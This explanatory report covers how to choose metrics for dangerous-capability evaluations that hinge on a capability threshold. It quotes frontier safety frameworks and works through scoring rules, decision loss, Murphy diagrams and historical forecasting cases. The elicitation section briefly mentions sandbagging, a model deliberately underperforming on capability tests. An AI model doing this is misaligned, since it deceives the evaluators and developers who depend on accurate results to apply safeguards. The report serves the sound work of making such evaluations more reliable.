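# Choosing metrics for dangerous-capability evaluations that turn on a threshold

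## What does a capability threshold decide, and what must be measured?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it unaided. Evaluators give the model tasks in a field such as biology, hacking or AI research and record how far it gets. The results matter because AI developers have made promises that depend on them. A developer names in advance a level of capability that it considers dangerous, called a capability threshold, and describes the stricter safeguards it intends to have ready when one of its models reaches that level. It sets out these thresholds and safeguards in a frontier safety framework, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists twelve developers that have published a framework, including Anthropic,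 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

A developer uses a capability threshold to decide whether to apply stricter safeguards to an AI model. The decision is yes or no, but models and their test scores improve by degrees, so someone has to set a cutoff and judge whether the model has crossed it.

### How three developers word the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first is a model that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also at double the fastest extended rate it has seen without them, measured over at least three model generations.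 It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold effective scale-up. A year at double the rate contains two normal years of progress, so its effective scale-up is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

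The pace route describes a trend across many models, so a company can meet the threshold by this route without identifying a single model that crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days earlier, judged it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by mid-July.

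Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) uses two capability levels. In OpenAI's summary of that version, a High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time on 1 September 2026, when it gave Astra that rating for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a suitably equipped Astra can, without a human guiding each step, find previously unknown security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them.

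Google DeepMind follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which centres on "Critical Capability Levels", the levels at which a model without mitigations "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". To set a level, Google traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identifies "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to complete them. Its levels for machine-learning research, for instance, are meant to identify when a model's research ability could, if badly managed, reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks.

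None of these thresholds is a test score. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Someone has to translate the wording into a measurement later, usually when a model is already finished or half-finished and a decision about it is pending.

### What a crossing sets in motion

OpenAI's rules, as summarised by The Decoder, require safeguards before deployment at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level. Astra was the first practical example. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 only that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had nonetheless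 paused any activity involving Astra that fell short of its enhanced security requirements. The precautions therefore began more than three weeks before the verdict on Astra's level. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from one stage of development to the next, and had introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use.

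Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI-development activity, run ambitious security research projects, examine its models systematically for misaligned behaviour, and publish risk reports that at least one outside party reviews. The industry recommendations are more demanding. They say a developer should make a strong argument that even teams backed by top-tier states will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own. It promises to delay development until it can make such an argument only if it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The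 promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant.

When a model crosses a capability threshold, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It considers, among other things, what comparable public models can already do and how well protected they are. For misuse risks, Google requires deployment mitigations only for external releases, so internal use and further development can continue without them.

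That leaves much to the companies. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer ultimately decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors being no safer. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and management decides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the April 2025 version, objects that the framework contains little about the evaluations themselves or the level of assurance they should reach. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update but finds that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Outsiders who get access may be unable to publish the evidence behind their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October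 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

Measurement still matters when executives make the decision, because they rely on the results, and misleading results will misinform even a scrupulous executive.

### From a real capability to an action

An AI model crosses another of Anthropic's thresholds if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Nobody can test that directly, so an evaluator picks a proxy test, a measurable task that stands in for the capability. It might be a set of written questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, or a supervised trial in which novices attempt a harmless procedure with and without the AI model. The test yields a score, the evaluator turns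 the score into a verdict, and the developer acts on the verdict. Errors can occur at every step, and also before the test begins.

The wording of a threshold may leave unclear what should be measured. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's research threshold referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explains in its version history that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and that it meant the rate. Doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress, so a survey of staff productivity, however precise, could have measured the wrong quantity.

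A proxy test may not match the capability it stands for. A model can answer every written question and still be little use to a novice whose cell culture has died, in which case a high score overstates the danger. A test may also withhold tools that a real attacker would have, so that a low score understates it. For AI research, Google can partly avoid this problem by looking at how much its models speed up its own work. It justifies this by arguing that no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into such research than it does. For misuse, however, outsiders may try much harder to draw out a dangerous capability than Google did in its tests, and Google accepts that its evaluations must be conservative to allow for that.

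Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, extra training and repeated attempts to get a model's best performance. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason in writing before it answers, or sampling several answers and keeping the best. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. Still, when weak elicitation distorts a score, it almost always lowers it. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 OpenAI listed sandbagging among the areas for which it was still developing threat models and evaluations.

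Suppose the threshold corresponds to solving 50% of the tasks on some test, and a model could solve 60% with good elicitation but solves only 45% with the evaluator's prompting. On a test of 50 independent tasks, the model would still score 50% or more by chance in over a quarter of runs, so the evaluator might reach the right verdict by luck. With a thousand tasks, the measured score would be close to 45%, and the verdict would be wrong nearly every time. Adding tasks reduces chance error but not the error from weak elicitation.

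Turning a score into a verdict also takes judgment. The evaluator needs an action limit, the measured score at which to act, and may sensibly set it below the threshold to allow for errors like the one above. Frameworks seldom specify this limit. OpenAI's August statement on Astra rested on expert assessments as well as test results. When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, it said that reaching such verdicts confidently now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google also warns that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

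Finally, safeguards can arrive late or fail even when the verdict is correct. The resulting harm may look just like harm from a bad measurement, but a better test would not have prevented it.

### Four outcomes

Once the evaluator has to say "above" or "below", there are four ways it can turn out.

| | Evaluator concludes "below" | Evaluator concludes "above" |
|---|---|---|
| **AI model is below the threshold** | Correct clearance: development continues under ordinary safeguards | False alarm: the developer pays for delay and restrictions it did not need |
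| **AI model is above the threshold** | Missed crossing: a dangerous model runs under safeguards meant for a weaker one | Correct alarm: the stricter safeguards apply |

With a given test, an evaluator can usually miss fewer crossings only by accepting more false alarms. An evaluator could avoid missed crossings entirely by always answering "above", or avoid false alarms entirely by always answering "below". The share of correct verdicts is therefore a poor metric. If nine in ten models are below the threshold, an evaluator who always answers "below" is right 90% of the time but misses every crossing.

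Using the table also requires knowing the truth in its left-hand column, which often stays unknown in practice. If a cleared model causes no disaster, it may have been safe, or it may have been dangerous but nobody tried to misuse it.

### Scoring models and ranking methods

In this field, "metric" can mean a score for an AI model or a score for a method, and people often confuse the two. A model's score measures its capability on a test, so a model that solves 60% of the hacking tasks is better at hacking on that test than one that solves 45%. A method is a procedure for estimating or forecasting a model's capability. It includes the choice of test, the elicitation, and any statistics used to turn the raw results or the past trend into a figure. A method's score measures how good its estimates or forecasts are, regardless of how capable the models look.

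A test on which every current model scores near zero is useless for ranking those models. It may still be excellent evidence that they are all below a threshold, provided the elicitation was thorough and failing the test really implies lacking the capability. Conversely, a test can separate the leading models finely without showing which of them are dangerous. To rank evaluation methods, one also needs a different sort of data, with many cases and a way to check the method's answer in each. The best check is against the true capability, but since that is rarely known, a later and more thorough measurement can be used instead.

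Forecasting methods belong in the ranking because the frameworks depend on them. Google sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, which is effectively a forecast. Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" allows a threshold decision to be based on a forecast alone.

Three obvious measures for grading a method are average error, directional accuracy and decision loss. Average error is the typical distance between the method's estimates and the truth, whether those estimates are too high or too low. Directional accuracy is the share of cases in which it correctly predicts whether the next value will be higher or lower than the last. Decision loss is the total harm from the missed threshold crossings and false alarms that result from acting on its output, and it can count a missed crossing more heavily than a false alarm. A method can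 do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

The simplest form of decision loss assumes that only the side of the threshold a model falls on matters, not its distance from the threshold. If the threshold is a score of 50, estimates of 51 and 95 call for the same safeguards. Estimating 5 for a model whose true score is 49 causes no decision loss, even though it raises the average error considerably. This assumption follows from a strict reading of a framework with a single threshold.

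The frameworks give some reason to think that a model's distance from a threshold matters. In April 2026 Google added lower "Tracked Capability Levels", to which it applies its mitigations proportionately. When a model reaches an alert threshold but its risks remain acceptable and its capabilities remain far from the critical level, Google may reset the alert. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Each added threshold makes an error of a given size more likely to change what the developer does.

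## Why can three sensible metrics pick three different winners?

Average error, directional accuracy and decision loss each measure something an evaluator might reasonably want from a method, yet each can rank a different method first. In the invented example below, the capability threshold is a score of 50 and the last known score is 20. Six AI models then appear one after another. Three methods, A, B and C, each estimate every model's score before a more thorough measurement gives the true score.

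| | True score | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30 | 31 | 24 | 38 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 39 | 33 | 47 |
| Model 3 | 36 | 41 | 35 | 45 |
| Model 4 | 48 | 47 | 40 | 55 |
| Model 5 | 52 | 49 | 49 | 58 |
| Model 6 | 60 | 59 | 53 | 68 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | **2.0** | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| **Correct directions** | | 5 of 6 | **6 of 6** | 5 of 6 |
| **Missed crossings** | | 1 | 1 | 0 |
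| **False alarms** | | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Decision loss at a cost ratio of 10** | | 10 | 10 | **1** |

Method A's errors are 1, 1, 5, 1, 3 and 1, so its mean absolute error is 12/6, or 2.0.

Directional accuracy compares each estimate with the true score of the previous model. Five of the six models improved on their predecessor. The exception was model 3, which scored 36 after model 2 scored 40. Only method B predicted this fall.

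For the decision loss, suppose the evaluator acts whenever an estimate is 50 or more. Methods A and B both put model 5 at 49 when its true score was 52, so each misses one crossing. Method C puts model 4 at 55 when its true score was 48, which is a false alarm. Counting in units of one false alarm,

decision loss = (cost ratio × missed crossings) + false alarms.

If one kind of error counts 10 times as much as the other, a ratio chosen only for illustration, methods A and B each have a loss of 10 and method C has a loss of 1. Acting on method C therefore gives the smallest loss, even though it has the largest average error.

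### Which thresholds each metric counts

All three metrics count wrong verdicts, but they count them at different thresholds. Write x for the estimate, y for the true score and θ for any threshold a framework might have used. The estimate gives the wrong verdict at θ when θ separates x from y, so that one of them is below θ and the other is not. Method A's estimate of 49 for model 5, whose true score is 52, gives the wrong verdict at every threshold above 49 and up to 52. That range is 3 points long, and the absolute error is also 3. The two always match:

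absolute error = |x − y| = ∫ e(θ) dθ, where e(θ) is 1 if θ separates x from y, and 0 otherwise.

The mean absolute error over the six models is the area under a curve that plots, for each possible threshold, the share of models a method puts on the wrong side. If somebody picked a threshold at random between 0 and 100, method A would put a model on the wrong side 2% of the time and method C 7.5%. Mean absolute error therefore suits an evaluator who has no idea where the threshold will be and minds both kinds of mistake equally.

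Decision loss depends on only one point on that curve, the one at the current threshold of 50. Each of the three methods makes exactly one mistake there. Method C wins only because its kind of mistake carries a smaller penalty, and the three would tie if both kinds were penalized equally.

Weighting underestimates more heavily than overestimates can change the ranking even when the evaluator averages over every threshold. Underestimates cause missed crossings, so an evaluator might give each point of underestimation a weight of 10 and each point of overestimation a weight of 1. Method A underestimates by 6 points in total and overestimates by 6, so its loss is 66. Method B underestimates by 32 points, for a loss of 320. Method C only overestimates, by 45 points in total, so its loss is 45. Method C now beats method A, although the calculation doesn't use the number 50, and the same is true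 whenever the ratio of the two weights is above 6.5. Average error and decision loss can therefore rank methods differently for two separate reasons, because they cover different thresholds and because they weight the two mistakes differently.

The weights given to underestimates and overestimates also affect which number a method should report. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) sets out which summary of a forecaster's beliefs minimises each kind of expected error. For ordinary absolute error it is the median, the value the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. When underestimates are penalised ten times as heavily as overestimates, it is a much higher value, which the truth has only a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding. It would therefore be unfair to rank teams on one scale without telling them whether to report a best guess or a cautious upper figure.

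Directional accuracy uses a threshold that moves. *How does node centrality in a financial network affect asset price prediction?* (2023) gives a standard formula, which counts a forecast as correct when

(true value − last value) × (forecast − last value) ≥ 0.

The product is negative exactly when the last value lies between the forecast and the true value, so a forecast in the wrong direction also gives the wrong verdict at a threshold equal to the last value. In the example, those thresholds are 20, 30, 40, 36, 48 and 52. None of them is 50, so method B's perfect record is weak evidence that it can detect a crossing. Predicting "up" every time would have scored 5 out of 6, the same as methods A and C. A method that always repeats the last value would score 100%, because the product would always be zero, so an evaluator has to decide beforehand how to treat a forecast of no change.

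Directional accuracy also ignores the size of a forecast. *Introducing the CZAR Loss* (2026), which is about predicting financial returns, treats each forecast as a signal plus random noise and assumes that both the true changes and the noise follow bell curves centred on zero. If s is the ratio of signal to noise, then

directional accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan(s).

When signal and noise are equally strong, s is 1 and the forecaster gets the direction right 75% of the time. Halving every forecast leaves that figure unchanged, because it halves the signal and the noise together. But if the original forecasts equalled the true change plus noise of the same typical size, halving them would cut the mean squared error in half. A forecaster can thus improve its average error considerably just by predicting smaller changes. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) found that two language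 models that made small forecasts scored near the top on squared error but did worse than a coin flip on direction.

### Squared error and distance from the threshold

Root mean squared error is the other common way to report average error. Evaluators square each error, average the squares and take the square root, which never changes a ranking. Squared error is also a sum over thresholds:

(x − y)² = 2 ∫ |y − θ| e(θ) dθ.

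Squared error covers the same thresholds as absolute error but gives a wrong verdict more weight the farther the true score is from the threshold. In the earlier example, with an estimate of 49 and a true score of 52, that distance falls from almost 3 points just above 49 to zero at 52. Added up over the range, the distances form a triangle with an area of 4.5, and doubling that gives the squared error of 9, or 3 squared.

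The mean squared errors in the example are 6.3 for method A, 34.7 for B and 57.2 for C, so the order is the same as before. However, squaring gives larger errors more weight. Method A's 5-point error on model 3 accounts for 42% of its total absolute error but 66% of its total squared error.

Ehm and colleagues explain the difference with two kinds of gamble. The first is a simple bet on whether an outcome will exceed some level. The winnings and losses are fixed, so an outcome just short of the level loses the bettor as much as one far below it. The second is an investment, in which someone buys a share of a company for a fixed price and gains or loses according to how far the eventual revenue is above or below that price. Absolute error adds up the regrets from the bets, and squared error adds up those from the investments. A framework with a single threshold and one set of safeguards is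 more like the bet, but the investment is a better comparison if the expected harm grows steadily as an uncontrolled model goes further past the threshold.

These are two members of a much larger family. Ehm and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, every score that rewards a forecaster for reporting its honest mean is a weighted sum of single-threshold scores, and likewise for the median and other quantiles:

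S(x, y) = ∫ w(θ) S_θ(x, y) dθ.

Here S_θ is the loss at one threshold and w(θ) is the weight on that threshold. Choosing a metric from the family means choosing the weights. Someone who reports mean absolute error has given every threshold the same weight, perhaps without intending to.

### When a method reports a probability

A method may also report a probability p that the AI model is above the threshold. The outcome y is 1 if the model is above it and 0 if not. To grade these forecasts, an evaluator needs a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

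Some scores that look natural fail this test. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 9% chance of a crossing, and the evaluator grades the forecast by the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y. If the forecaster says 9%, the expected penalty is 0.09 × 0.91 + 0.91 × 0.09, or about 0.16. If the forecaster says 0%, it drops to 0.09. The forecaster does best by hiding a risk that may well be large enough to act on. The Brier score, (p − y)², removes this incentive, because the expected penalty is 0.082 for saying 9% and 0.09 for saying 0%.

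The Brier score is a sum as well, this time over action probabilities. Let c be the action probability, so that the developer takes precautions when p is above c. Charge c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a missed crossing. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, point out that these charges match a decision-maker for whom the two costs stand in exactly that proportion. With a cost ratio of 10, c is 1/11, or about 9%. Then

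(p − y)² = 2 ∫ L_c(p, y) dc, with c running from 0 to 1,

where L_c is the charge at action probability c. If a method says 30% and the model turns out to be above the threshold, everyone with an action probability between 30% and 100% misses the crossing. Their charges 1 − c add up to 0.245, and twice that is 0.49, the square of 0.7.

The Brier score thus gives every action probability the same weight, so only a fifth of the weight falls below 20%, where a developer who fears missed crossings would act. The other popular proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, is −ln p when the crossing happens and −ln(1 − p) when it does not. It gives action probability c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), so 9% gets about three times as much weight as 50%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked the equivalent relation for a forecaster's shortfall from an ideal forecaster. For one forecasting rule,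 the direct calculation and the weighted sum over thresholds both gave 0.0891 bits per round.

The logarithmic weight grows without limit near zero, although some extra weight there seems right for rare disasters. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare forecasts of solar flares in which the Korean Space Weather Agency beats Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193. On the logarithmic score, the Korean forecast comes last with an infinite penalty because it ruled out something that then occurred. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to take small differences between small probabilities so seriously. A developer that acts at 9% would make the same decision with a forecast of 1% or 0.01%, so the logarithmic score can punish errors that do not affect the decision. A harsh penalty still makes sense for a method that declares a crossing impossible,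 because another developer, or the same one after revising its costs, might act at a much lower probability.

A method can also give a whole probability distribution for the model's score, which is usually graded with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). At each possible threshold, the distribution implies a probability that the model's score is above it. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores of these probabilities over all thresholds. Because the Brier score already averages over action probabilities, the CRPS averages over both capability thresholds and action probabilities. Decision loss uses only one of each, in the example a threshold of 50 and an action probability of 1 in 11.

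### Murphy diagrams

The ranking depends on the weights, so an evaluator can avoid choosing them by comparing the methods' losses at every threshold. Ehm and colleagues proposed plotting each method's average loss against the threshold and called the plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Lower curves are better. The horizontal axis shows the capability threshold for point estimates and the action probability for probability forecasts.

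The table gives a few points from the curves for methods A, B and C. For each threshold, it shows the total loss over the six models if the evaluator acts at that threshold, with a cost ratio of 10.

| Threshold | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 45 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 48 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 54 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 65 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

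With the same estimates but a threshold of 54 instead of 50, method A would have made no mistakes and won outright. Its curve jumps up and down because it makes small errors in both directions, and an underestimate adds a penalty of 10 whenever the threshold falls between the estimate and the true value.

If one method's curve is never higher than another's, the first method does at least as well under every score in the family, whatever the weights. Statisticians say that it dominates the other. An evaluator has to argue about weights only if the curves cross, because each method then does better under some choice of weights. None of methods A, B and C dominates another. Method A loses less than method B at 45 but more at 40, and method C does best at 50 but worst at 65.

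Checking for dominance takes little work when the set of cases is finite. The curves in the table can change only at values that one of the methods estimated or that a model actually scored, so an evaluator needs to compare them only at those values. For squared-error scores, the list of values to compare is slightly different but still finite.

Dominance may be rare, though. Ehm and colleagues compared ten forecasters' probabilities for 21 events, using artificial data designed to resemble a public forecasting survey. One forecaster dominated the other in just three of the 45 pairs.

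Where two curves cross can also show what went wrong. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) found that Australian meteorologists' thunderstorm forecasts matched or beat an automated system except for people who act at probabilities between 22% and 29%. The meteorologists had regularly capped their forecasts just below 30%, which helped users who act at 30% or more and hurt those who act slightly below it. An AI evaluator who regularly lowers risk estimates to stay below a reporting level would produce a similar bump in the curve.

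A crossing may also be due to chance, so Loveday and colleagues draw confidence bands around the difference between two curves. Ehm and colleagues do the same for two American surveys of expected inflation. Over 129 quarters the curves crossed prominently, but the bands included zero at every threshold, so the data did not establish that either survey was better at any of them.

### Giving more weight to the region around the threshold

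Decision loss at a single threshold discards most of the information in the estimates, and the average over all thresholds includes many that nobody will use. A compromise is to average only over thresholds near the one in force. This also suits dangerous-capability evaluations because evaluators seldom know exactly which test score corresponds to a framework's wording. If they think the threshold is somewhere between 45 and 55, they can reasonably spread the weight over that range.

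In the example, method A's errors cover 4 points of the range from 45 to 55, method B's cover 8 and method C's cover 12. Method A is therefore the most accurate near the threshold as well as overall, and it wins if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the kind that A and B make is ten times as bad as the kind that C makes, the totals become 40, 80 and 12, and method C wins. Even when a metric covers only the range near the threshold, someone still has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

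With larger samples, the region alone can matter a great deal. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, split squared error at a chosen point into two parts, one for decision thresholds below it and one for those above. He simulated 10,000 forecasts from each of two systems. The first had small errors when the true value was low and large errors when it was high, and the second was equally accurate throughout. Their mean squared errors were 4.14 and 4.02, too close to pick a winner. For thresholds below 10, however, the first system's error was 0.61 and the second's was 2.65, while for thresholds of 10 and above the errors were 3.53 and 1.36. The second system was therefore far better for someone with a high threshold, which the overall average would not have shown.

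*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) notes that when squared error is cut off in this way, so that only the part above the threshold counts, it penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss if forecast and outcome are equally far from the threshold on opposite sides. Suppose the threshold is 50. Estimating 45 for a model that truly scores 55 gives a penalty of 25, while estimating 55 for a model that truly scores 45 gives a penalty of 75. Both errors are scored over the thresholds from 50 to 55, but squared error weights each threshold by its distance from the true score, and those distances are larger when the true score is 45. An evaluator who thinks a missed crossing is ten times as bad as a false alarm would therefore be using a score that penalises false alarms more. Weighted absolute error avoids this problem by setting an explicit penalty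 for each kind of mistake.

The same weighting works for probability distributions. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a threshold-weighted CRPS, which multiplies the Brier score at each threshold by a weight before adding up the results. Weather researchers often set the weight to 1 above some extreme value and 0 below it, as *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) does to compare an AI weather model with one based on physics. That makes sense for floods, where all higher levels matter. For a capability threshold, a weight that peaks at the threshold and fades on both sides seems more suitable. *CRPS-Based Targeted Sequential Design with Application in Chemical Space* (2025) uses such a weight, a bell curve centred on the threshold.

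A weight of zero gives a forecaster no reason to be careful in the ignored region, although the score is still proper because the forecaster can't improve it by misreporting there. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) addresses this by combining the weighted score with the ordinary one, so that every part of the forecast affects the result. This would help if a framework later added a lower threshold, since forecasters would already have had a reason to forecast honestly there.

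### Why not score only the dangerous models?

If evaluators grade methods only on the AI models that proved to be above the threshold, a method that classifies every model as above it gets a perfect score. Grading this way will be tempting after an accident, because those are the cases that mattered most and people will want to know which evaluators predicted the danger.

More sophisticated grading does not fix this. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each partly predictable and partly random, with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it honestly. Another knew just as much but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all cases, the honest forecaster had a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the exaggerator 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerator won, with an error of 1.16 against the honest forecaster's 1.35.

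Extreme outcomes usually combine a high predictable part with a lot of upward luck. Honest forecasts can't include the luck, so they tend to look too low when judged only on extreme cases. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting past cases by outcome creates this bias even when the forecasts are well calibrated (events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time). The size of the effect depends on how much luck is involved. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the honest forecaster won even on the extreme cases when outcomes were highly predictable.

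Selecting cases by what the methods predicted can also distort a comparison. Taggart imagines a weather agency that compares two systems only on hours when at least one of them forecasts 20 millimetres of rain or more. The second system's operator sees the first system's forecast before issuing their own. They can forecast 20 millimetres whenever they expect that figure to score better than the first system's forecast, just to get the hour counted. A developer that reviewed only the models somebody had flagged would allow similar gaming. It is safe to take all the models that one method estimated near 50 and check how they turned out, as long as nobody uses that selection to compare methods.

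Threshold-weighted scores keep all the cases and apply the weights to thresholds, where forecasters cannot exploit them. With such a score, where lower is better, Lerch and colleagues got 0.018 for the honest forecaster and 0.575 for the exaggerator. A third forecaster, who knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes, scored 0.019. The score therefore penalized exaggeration heavily but gave the honest forecaster almost no credit for knowing more than the long-run distribution.

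That weakness showed up in their other experiments, which tested how often each score would lead a researcher to pick the better of two forecasts. The weighted scores generally did no better than the ordinary ones, and the ordinary logarithmic score often did best because it uses information from the whole distribution. So an evaluator should weight a score because certain thresholds matter more to the decision, not in the hope of making a small data set more informative.

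### What a fixed action limit hides

The decision losses in the example all assume an action limit of 50, the same as the capability threshold. A limit of 48 would have made every verdict correct and the loss zero with method A or B, and a limit of 56 would have done the same with method C. Such limits exist because each method ranks the two dangerous models above the four safe ones. Loss at a fixed limit therefore depends on the choice of limit as well as on the method.

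Dimitriadis and colleagues split the average score into a penalty for poor calibration, a credit for discrimination and a term for the inherent difficulty of the cases. A forecaster discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the cases that turn out positive, and is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the cases it puts at 10% turn out positive. Multiplying calibrated forecasts by the same factor ruins their calibration but doesn't change their discrimination, as long as none hits 100%. Loveday and colleagues simulated an ideal forecaster and two others that stated half and double its probabilities. All three discriminated equally well, but their Brier scores were 0.100, 0.106 and 0.125 respectively. Someone who acts at 9% and trusts the halved forecasts would fail to act whenever the real probability was between 9% and 18%.

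Poor calibration is often easier to repair than poor discrimination. Method C's overestimates are all between 6 and 9 points and average 7.5. If the evaluator subtracts 7.5 from each of Method C's estimates, the mean absolute error falls from 7.5 to 0.8, all six directions are right, and there are no missed crossings or false alarms at 50. Method C then goes from worst on average error to best on all three metrics. Method A's errors already average zero, so subtracting their average changes nothing.

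This repair and the action limits of 48 and 56 all rely on knowing the six true scores. A real evaluator would have to set the correction or the limit from earlier models and hope that the pattern continued. Method A works perfectly only with an action limit above 47 and no higher than 49, while method B does so with any limit above 40 and up to 49. Method B would therefore be much easier to use safely with a lower limit, an advantage that none of the three original metrics shows. To compare the methods fairly, the evaluator could choose each method's limit on one set of past models and then measure the loss on another.

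Six cases are far too few for such an exercise, or for choosing a method at all. If method A had estimated 50 for model 5 instead of 49, its mean absolute error would have fallen from 2.0 to 1.8 and its decision loss from 10 to zero, moving it from joint last place to first. An evaluator who ignored the evidence and always answered "above" would have raised four false alarms, for a decision loss of 4, and beaten both method A and method B. Any reported decision loss is worth comparing with the losses from always answering "above" and always answering "below".

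Decision loss is also noisy when mistakes are rare. Only two of the six models are above the threshold. If misses are independent, a method that misses one dangerous model in ten would catch both 81% of the time, and a method that misses three in ten would still catch both 49% of the time. Both methods could easily have perfect records here, and an evaluator couldn't tell from those records that one was three times as likely to miss the next dangerous model.

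## Do the metrics disagree on real data, and when does direction matter?

Methods A, B and C are fictional, so their disagreement could be an artifact of the numbers chosen for them. But forecasters have found the same disagreement in real data since 1884, first for tornadoes and later for interest rates, pig prices, electricity and epidemics. In some of these fields, directional accuracy has been a better guide to a forecast's value than average error. Whether the same is true for AI depends on what the user of the forecast has to decide.

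### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would occur in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. Allan Murphy, after whom the Murphy diagram is named, pooled the results into one table in *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996). Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. Tornadoes also occurred in 23 cases where he had forecast none. In the other 2,680 cases he forecast none and none occurred, so 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts (96.6%) were correct.

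Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert called Finley's reasoning a "serious fallacy" because it treated predicting a tornado and predicting no tornado as equally difficult, although tornadoes were very rare.

Decision loss reverses the ranking of the two if a missed tornado is bad enough relative to a false alarm. Let r be the cost ratio, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Finley's loss is 23r + 72 and the loss from never announcing a tornado is 51r, so Finley wins when r is above 72/28, or about 2.6. Always announcing a tornado avoids every miss but raises 2,752 false alarms, so it beats Finley only when r is above about 117.

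| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct forecasts | Peirce's score | Decision loss at a cost ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley | 28 | 72 | 23 | 96.6% | **0.52** | **302** |
| Finley with a coin toss | 14 | 37 | 37 | 97.4% | 0.26 | 407 |
| Never announce | 0 | 0 | 51 | **98.2%** | 0 | 510 |
| Always announce | 51 | 2,752 | 0 | 1.8% | 0 | 2,752 |

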